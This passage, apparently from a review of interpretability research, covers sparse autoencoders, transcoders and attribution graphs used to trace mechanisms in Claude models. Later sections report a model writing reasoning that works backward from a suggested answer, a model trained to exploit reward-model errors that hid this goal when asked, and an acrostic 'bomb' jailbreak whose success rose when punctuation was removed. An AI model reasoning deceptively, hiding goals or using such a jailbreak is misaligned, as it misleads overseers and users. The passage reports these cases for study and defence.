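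Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct measure of whether a dictionary was right and used the training loss as a proxy for interpretability. They tested whether a concept was present when its unit was active, but had no good general way to test whether the unit was active whenever the concept was present. They also expected some features to be spread over several layers, including layers after the one they studied, and their dictionaries could not capture these. They found units for things such as deception and insecure code, but said they had not shown that any of these were useful for safety.

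### Similar features in separately trained models

Olah and colleagues had only anecdotes to support their 2020 claim that different networks form similar features. Dictionaries let researchers test the claim on thousands of features. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer on the same text, with different random starting weights, and then trained a dictionary on it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they looked for the feature in the second whose activations correlated most strongly with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search on the two models' neurons. For the features that responded to Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences, the best match had a correlation above 0.9.

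Matched features could still affect the output differently. The two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in how much they raised or lowered the score of each token in the vocabulary. In one extreme case, both models had a feature for abbreviations of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and the activations had a correlation of 0.98 while the effects on the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Both features strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next in such citations, but their effects differed on thousands of tokens that were implausible there. The researchers attributed these small differences to interference. When they counted only the effects on tokens that actually came next, features with similar activations also tended to have similar effects.

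So the features don't depend on one particular training run. But the similarity could come from the two models' shared design, their shared training text, or the method used to produce both dictionaries. The comparison with neurons also somewhat favours the dictionaries, because each feature had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Researchers later found that many units differ even between dictionaries trained on the same model from different starting weights.

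Evidence from more varied models was still anecdotal. Earlier language models with a different activation function had neurons for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and the new dictionaries also contained base64 features. Features for Canada, Australia and Africa resembled "region neurons" that other researchers had found in a model of images and text. The one-layer transformer had no clear equivalent of that model's emotion neurons.

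### Features that split as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*. Their dictionary of 512 units had one base64 feature, and their dictionary of 4,096 units had three that together covered roughly the same text. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature made the model less likely to predict that the next token would start with a digit, because the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the team decoded the strings and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for these distinctions in so small a model, so they would not have been found with probes, which have to be built for a distinction someone already has in mind.

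Features may also merge as they become more specific, so the splits do not form a neat tree. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary with 16,384 units had one feature for "the" in machine learning texts, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. An even larger dictionary had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the". In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also covered new subjects. The larger two had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, with no counterpart in the smallest.

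Feature splitting might reveal how the model organises its features. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has a fixed set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives one unit to each cluster. If so, a small dictionary would fairly summarise a large one, and researchers would not need to know the correct number of features. They also considered that some features might be continuous, like points along a curve, in which case a dictionary could keep dividing them indefinitely.

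The sparsity penalty could also cause splitting on its own. In the three-unit example, it favours a unit for "the" in physics text even if the network stores the word and the subject separately. Bricken and colleagues accepted this possibility but thought the network probably did have some combined features, because these allow sharper predictions. With separate features, the network could only add the tokens likely after "the" to those likely in physics, while a combined feature could favour the tokens likely after "the" in physics.

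Both accounts can explain why the narrow features favour different words, since "the" plus physics would also produce different predictions from "the" plus algebra. Deciding between them would require evidence that a combined feature does more than the sum of its parts, and the examples of "the" do not provide it.

Splitting also makes it risky to conclude that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive. The Arabic feature in the 4,096-unit dictionary was inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. Later work found this to be a general problem. Narrow features replace a broad feature in some cases, so the broad feature's label covers cases it doesn't detect.

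### Features that follow one another

In the one-layer model, a feature can make the model output a token that activates another feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compared such chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. In the simplest example, a base64 feature makes base64 tokens more likely, and these tokens activate the same feature again.

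Two features help the model produce names in program code such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One is active on the capitalised words and makes an underscore likely, and the other is active on the underscore and makes another capitalised word likely. A similar pair handles Tamil, whose characters each take up two tokens. One feature is active on the first half of a character and makes the second half likely, and the other does the reverse. The researchers also drew a system of four features that produces HTML tags and indentation. In a much larger dictionary, they found a sequence of features that reproduced part of a phrase from software licences, "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". They were surprised that a model with 512 neurons could represent something so specific.

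These chains come largely from the training text. The features interact because capitals and underscores alternate in the human-written code the model learned to predict, not because the model learned features that would work together. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output might be different, because its features could adapt to one another.

The number of states also depends on the dictionary. Most of the examples come from the 512-unit dictionary, because the same systems were much more complicated in the next larger one. Even the HTML diagram left out what happens after the model begins a link. The team showed that one can describe some of the model's writing with such chains, but gave no figures for how often its output followed them. The chains connect features only through the text, and explaining how one feature produces another inside a model required different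 methods.

### One feature for several languages and for pictures

Claude 3 Sonnet's features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues gave it the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The same feature had the highest average activation in every language. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. A feature for discussions of software "backdoors" also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

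The unit's responses to pictures of the bridge are hard to explain as a product of the dictionary or its training text, because the dictionary was not trained on activation vectors from images. The unit could respond only if Sonnet represented a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it in partly the same direction. A list of labels alone would not have revealed this about the model.

It is much less clear how common such features are. The researchers chose the pictures by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. Some units were active on almost any picture, so before ranking the units for a photograph of the bridge, the researchers removed those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The multilingual test covered only one unit. A larger dictionary might have split that unit by language, although a single unit could cover several languages only if their directions lay close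 together. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers measured how much models share between languages and found more overlap in a larger model.

The researchers could better test what a unit responded to by using code, because a line of code either contains a mistake or doesn't. One unit was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers set it to a high value, the model reported an error in correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to code that contained an error with the output that the corrected code would have produced. Most other units for elements of code were specific to a few related languages. Those for Python, for example, were somewhat active on Java but not on Haskell.

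Another unit was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was inactive when the function multiplied them, but active when the function called a second function that did the adding. When the researchers set this unit to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet predicted that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3, and wrote that the function returned the sum. So the unit's activity depends on what the code does, at least in these examples, and the model uses it to work out the result. The researchers picked both code units because they were striking, so these examples do not show how abstract the average unit is.

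### Related features lie near each other

The toy models of 2022 suggested that features should spread out, because features with overlapping directions interfere. In the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found clusters instead. They thought the main reason was that some features have nearly the same effect on the output. For example, the base64 features for letters and for digits predict almost the same next tokens, differing mainly in how they predict digits. The model uses the same weights to turn both directions into predictions, so the directions must be similar for the predictions to be similar. In the toy models, each feature had its own output, so features had no such reason to cluster.

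Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features in Sonnet were by the cosine of the angle between their directions. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist regions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. Around a feature for immunology, there were separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines and laboratory techniques. Legal immunity was also nearby, but well apart from the medical groups. Around a feature for inner conflict, features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for legal conflict and relatively far from those for guilt.

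Related features may point in similar directions partly because of the dictionary. A larger dictionary that splits one San Francisco feature into eleven creates eleven similar directions. The text also contributes, since methods that compute word vectors directly from text place related words together too. The researchers described only three neighbourhoods in detail and did not count how often close features were unrelated. However, the angles are between directions that reconstruct Sonnet's activations, and the autoencoder was given no information about which features people would consider related.

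If the pattern is general, interference in large models is less random than in the toy networks. Pushing the activations towards the bridge will also raise the readings for Alcatraz, and the bridge is more likely to be confused with Alcatraz than with immunology. The pattern also helps researchers search a dictionary too large to read through. Templeton and colleagues found some interesting units by looking at the neighbours of ones they already knew.

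### How common a concept must be

Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To study what was missing, they took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt, recorded the five most active units on the last token, and had Sonnet write descriptions of those units. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The team compared the results with how often the concept's name appeared in text like the training data.

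The dictionaries usually had features for common concepts but not for rare ones, and larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Coverage depended on the number of units that were ever active, which grew much more slowly than the total number of units.

| Units in the dictionary | Inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens | Remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
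| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active units. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The threshold was about the same in all four categories, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided after the researchers adjusted for the number of active units. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active units.

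This result was measured more carefully than the other general results, but it may reflect the dictionaries more than the models. The autoencoders were trained on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so the researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a feature because Sonnet had seen it too rarely or because the autoencoder had. For the boroughs, the cause was probably the autoencoder, since Sonnet clearly knew them. A concept without its own feature may also be represented by a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

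The rule also bears on how much computing power a complete dictionary would need. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding all of them in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet itself. The concepts missing from a dictionary that is practical to train would mostly be rare ones, which makes it especially hard to use the dictionary to rule out behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger.

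## From lists of features to mechanisms, 2024 to 2025

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 34 million features. Reading their descriptions at one minute each would take about 65 years without a break, and would still not explain how the features work together. They form about 580 trillion pairs that might interact. Such a dictionary might contain a feature for Texas, one for capital cities and one that makes the model write "Austin", but it would not show whether the model uses the Texas feature when it names the state's capital.

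The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosophy of science, by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism performs its function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. A dictionary of features supplies only candidates for the parts. Olah described understanding the network as the final challenge, which would remain after researchers had overcome technical barriers such as superposition.

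### Tools for connecting features

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues built *sparse feature circuits* from the units of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can measure how much a unit matters to an output by ablating it and running the model again, but doing this for every unit takes too many runs. The team instead estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when a unit's activation changes slightly.

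Sparse autoencoders are awkward for finding mechanisms because they reconstruct the activations at one point in the network and leave the MLPs between points as they are. One feature's effect on a later one therefore passes through nonlinear neurons and depends on what else is active. Suppose a neuron applies ReLU to its total input. If a feature contributes 2 and everything else contributes −3, the neuron outputs zero with or without the feature. If everything else contributes 1, the feature raises the output from 1 to 3.

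A *transcoder* takes the place of an MLP's neurons by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using only a few active units. Each unit reads from the residual stream along an encoder direction and writes to it along a decoder direction. The strength of the direct connection between two units is the dot product of the earlier unit's decoder direction and the later unit's encoder direction, which is the same on every input. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders in 2024 to trace circuits on individual prompts.

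Features often persist through many layers, so separate transcoders for each layer represent the same feature repeatedly. A *crosscoder* avoids this by using one dictionary for several layers. Anthropic's researchers combined transcoders and crosscoders in the *cross-layer transcoder*, which they used in two papers published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

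Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, with the prediction errors summed over all layers.

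Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But this simplification can hide real steps. In the longer circuit, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the model itself works this way, the shorter circuit misrepresents its mechanism.

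Ameisen and colleagues expected the rest of their method to also give useful results with ordinary transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, in place of cross-layer transcoders. In their tests, both types of transcoder scored better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Cross-layer transcoders also left less of the computation unexplained than ordinary ones.

### How to build an attribution graph

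An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, while the model processed one prompt. To build one, researchers first replace all the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features, creating a *replacement model*. In tests on an 18-layer research model, a replacement model with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The tests covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

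The researchers then adjust the replacement model to fit the chosen prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much information each position takes from the others. They hold these patterns constant, along with the scaling factors that the model applies to its activations. They also add *error nodes*, which supply the part of each MLP output that the features did not predict. These corrections guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

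The only non-linear steps left are the thresholds of the features. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is therefore a simple product:

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

The first factor is the activation of the source. The second is the strength of the connection, added up over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a target add up to its value before the threshold, as in this example with invented numbers:

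| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The Texas feature accounts for half of the total. A tenth comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. Changing the Texas activation from 4 to −4 would change its effect from 2 to −2, reduce the total to zero, and switch off "say Austin".

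Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They convert the effects on each node into shares that add up to one, ignoring whether the effects are positive or negative. To calculate a node's influence, they multiply the shares along each path to the output and add the results. Suppose the Texas feature supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin". If Texas also supplies another 10% of the output's input directly, its influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.4. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of all nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, and their diagrams usually show these groups.

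All of this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test the original model. Researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation over a range of layers, then measure the effect on later features and the output. Within that range, the results have to agree with the graph because the procedure fixes the MLP outputs there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They finalized the labels and groups before running these tests, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results.

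### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both would produce the same answer, so we cannot tell them apart from the model's output on this prompt.

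In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers first labelled the features in the graph. Several were active on the word "capital". Others represented the idea of a capital more generally, including one that was active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The differences hardly mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped these features together. They made other groups for Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

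In the graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which activated "say Austin". The capital features activated "say a capital", which activated "say Austin" too. The Dallas features also connected directly to the output "Austin", so the graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut.

Inhibiting the groups of features in the original model gave results consistent with the two-step route. When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the capital features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features stayed nearly the same. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

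The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to identify the California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the new state's capital. Similar replacements worked with places that are not US states, but some needed larger changes to the activations.

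*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later tested how well the parts of this circuit carry over to other prompts by swapping the places in the Dallas and Oakland prompts. It also tested a few other kinds of prompt. It reports that 64% of early-layer features transferred, while late features that promote a particular answer were more specialised. This would be expected if prompts about different states share a general procedure and differ in the final answer, but the evidence comes from a small set of closely related examples.

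Haiku also used an unstated intermediate step in a medical case. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku's answer was visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and increased the activity of features for its other symptoms. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, another diagnosis it had represented. The researchers stressed that this was a textbook case and that doctors usually face much more ambiguous ones.

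### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

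These features also affected the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, changing these features anywhere other than the line break did not affect the final word.

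This is good evidence that Haiku selects possible endings in advance and writes towards them, at least in some poems. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned in the others, or the dictionary may have lacked the features. The case also supports starting from a decomposition, because the researchers used the graph to find a mechanism they weren't looking for. Once they knew where to look, simpler methods might have been enough to test it.

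### Adding by several routes at once

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by computing different properties of the answer in parallel. One route estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second route uses features that act like entries in an addition table, each responding to a particular pair of final digits.

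This intermediate step is needed because no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Other features must first recognise particular combinations. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is the sum of separate contributions from each number. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the threshold is zero and the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6.

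Ameisen and colleagues used interventions to show that the routes are largely separate. When they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the estimate of the sum stayed mostly intact, but Haiku answered 98, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. But when they suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 that adding two numbers ending in 6 would suggest.

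The table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku used it to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. So the model reuses part of its arithmetic where the problem is only implicit. It is still unclear how the model determines when to add in these cases, and which numbers to add.

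Addition is also a useful check on feature labels, because researchers can try every pair of two-digit numbers. They had looked only at samples of text when they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for a general feature for sums ending in 5. They made many such mistakes, even in a domain where the right answer is easy to define. Nobody can test a feature for refusal or legal conflict as completely, so labels for those features may be less accurate.

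Nikankin and colleagues had already found, by studying neurons, that language models add with a collection of rough rules. This makes the account of Haiku more credible, since the evidence does not come only from transcoders. It also means that the dictionary was not needed to discover the rules. Ameisen and colleagues added a description of how the rules combine, including the addition table between the inputs and the sum.

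### Shared circuits across languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that models represent some concepts in the same way in different languages. Researchers used attribution graphs to examine whether models also use the same computation across languages. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and separate features for the language determined which word Haiku wrote.

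To test this account, the researchers changed one component at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each of the three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. Some of these changes needed unnatural activations, and the synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before the answer changed.

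Lindsey and colleagues also measured the overlap on a larger set of texts. They translated paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese, recorded the features active in each version, and divided the number active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and higher than for unrelated paragraphs. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet.

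This is among the best-supported general findings in the two papers because it combines interventions with a measurement over many paragraphs. It suggests that larger models share more features between languages, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and the measured overlap would be lower if the dictionary split features by language. Sharing was incomplete. Of 27 multilingual features in the three circuits, 20 were active in every language, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. English had a privileged position because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

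### Declining to answer by default

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku says that it cannot find a record of him. The graph suggested that features for being unable to answer are active by default in a conversation with a user, and that features for familiar people and answerable questions switch them off. Haiku would then decline because these default features stay on, rather than because it has detected that it lacks the information. Michael Jordan's name activates the familiarity features, so Haiku answers "Basketball".

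When the researchers activated the familiarity features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport. When they inhibited the features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. This could explain some invented answers, since a name may activate these features even when the model has not learned the fact asked for. For example, Haiku wrongly named the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an author of a famous paper on image classification. Several familiarity features were weakly active on his name, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

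Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Many of the other effects required activations much higher than normal. The researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. It is also unclear whether Haiku has any estimate of the information it can recall, beyond whether a name is familiar.

### Written reasoning that differs from the computation

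Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph showed the parallel routes described above. The explanation need not match the computation, because the model learns to explain addition from explanations that people have written, and learns to add through a separate part of its training.

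The researchers found a more serious mismatch on a harder problem. They asked Haiku for a calculation that included the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that a person had obtained a final answer of 4. In its written reasoning, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, to be multiplied by 5. According to the graph, it had obtained 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Haiku less likely to give 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku consistently wrote reasoning that led to them.

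For comparison, the researchers asked for a calculation that included the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute. The graph showed Haiku computing the root of 64, and changing the suggested answer did not change the result. Researchers can therefore sometimes use attribution graphs to tell whether written reasoning reflects the computation or only supports a conclusion the model was given. However, they chose these examples with a good idea of what they might find, and the graph did not show why Haiku relied on the suggested answer in the earlier example.

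### Refusals and a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also inferred that Haiku first learned about many dangers separately, and that later training to act as an assistant connected them to a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, were mostly active in ordinary text. These features fed into features for harmful requests, which were mostly active in conversations with a user. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text had very few features for refusal.

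In another case, a word puzzle tricked Haiku into starting to give dangerous instructions. The initial letters of the words spelled "bomb", and the graph suggested that Haiku produced the letters by separate routes without first representing the whole word. It began to comply and refused only in its second sentence. Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help it change course, so the researchers predicted that the trick would work better if the prompt also told Haiku to leave out punctuation. They tried this, and the trick became somewhat more effective.

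The researchers also examined a model that a different team had trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model concealed this goal when asked. One feature represented the errors as described in the training documents. It was active in each of 100 short conversations, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. When asked for a poem, for example, the model often added a second one about the task, because it had been trained on documents stating that reward models scored such answers higher. Inhibiting features related to the errors reduced the probability of a second poem from about 48% to 12%. The researchers already knew of the hidden goal, so the result does not show that they would have found an unknown one.

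### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they called a biased sample, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku but not how common they are. Even in these cases, the diagrams covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

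Part of the computation is missing because the transcoder does not predict the MLP outputs perfectly. The largest dictionary for Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. These errors matter most on unusual inputs. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with irregular spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Haiku had recognised the request.

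The method also does not show why the model attends to one word rather than another. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". An induction head predicts "Sally" because that word followed "Aunt" before. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction. Similarly, when Haiku correctly chose option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues considered their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

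A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when they affect the answer. When Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan, for example, it matters that the features for declining are off. The researchers found those features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Without such a comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

Each graph also applies to only one prompt. The connections between features in the dictionary are the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could use them to describe the whole model. But among millions of features, many pairs have strong connections even though they are never active together, and these connections have no effect in practice. Restricting the analysis to features for addition gave a fairly clear general circuit, though for most other subjects the connections were hard to understand.

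Feature splitting makes it even harder to generalise from one prompt to another. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. The model might use the same mechanism on two prompts whose graphs contain different features. Grouping features by hand helps, but the groups depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

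Finally, the replacement may produce the same outputs through different steps. In the 18-layer model, one feature's influence on another in the graph was a fairly good predictor of the effect of ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.72). One layer after a change to the activations, the replacement and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error but did not make these responses more alike, and may have made them slightly less alike.

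### The grade of understanding reached

At their best, these studies explain how parts of a model produced a particular output, rather than just naming the parts. The account of the Dallas prompt identifies an intermediate step, shows what depends on it, and correctly predicts what happens when a researcher replaces it. But it leaves out how attention patterns form, as well as many smaller contributions.

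The studies reached the next grade, predicting or changing behaviour on new inputs, only in some cases, such as the effect of removing punctuation and the results from the 25 poems. Nobody used the graphs to predict Haiku's behaviour across a broad and representative set of prompts. The studies are also far from ruling out any behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence of safety, because their method has a significant chance of missing it.

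The results also suggest that a list of features can be useful without being fully accurate, at least for explaining selected behaviours. Ameisen and colleagues found a good deal of structure even with imperfect labels, and the Dallas explanation worked although its groups combined features with different meanings. Complete explanations would need a more accurate list, and the researchers doubted that cross-layer transcoders would be the best tool in the long term.

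### Extensions and tests after March 2025

Anthropic released open-source tools for building attribution graphs so that outside researchers could study circuits in other models, and included examples it had not yet analysed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then published joint replications and extensions. Researchers could now do this work without access to Anthropic's own model, though they still needed a suitable transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor.

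Later in 2025, Olah and others at Anthropic extended attribution graphs to attention. The original method paper had outlined a possible approach. If the query and the key are both sums of features, their dot product, which gives the attention score, is a sum over pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. For "Aunt Sally", one pair might consist of "this word is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous word was Aunt" at "Sally". This makes the analysis more complex, since a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs.

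Steering a model by changing one of its features sometimes has little effect on its behavior. In 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help to predict whether changing it will work. They published this as a preliminary result. If it holds up, knowing a feature's place in a circuit would help researchers choose an intervention, which they cannot do reliably from the feature's label alone.

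## Whether the features belong to the network or to the method, 2024 to 2026

The attribution graphs of 2025 explain a model's answers in terms of units that a transcoder learned. If another transcoder for the same model would have learned different units, part of each explanation comes from the transcoder. Steering shows only that a direction affects the model, and because a great many directions do, it cannot establish whether a unit belongs to the model or to the transcoder.

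### The same activations and different starting weights

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights. If the network has one correct set of features and the method finds it, the starting weights should not affect the result. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders of 32,768 units each on the output of the same MLP, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the starting weights.

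The units of a dictionary come in no particular order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair units across the two dictionaries. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their units. Dictionaries of about 131,000 units for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared only 30%.

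Many of the unshared units still had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary was active on fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. Someone who had trained only the other dictionary would probably have missed the citation unit.

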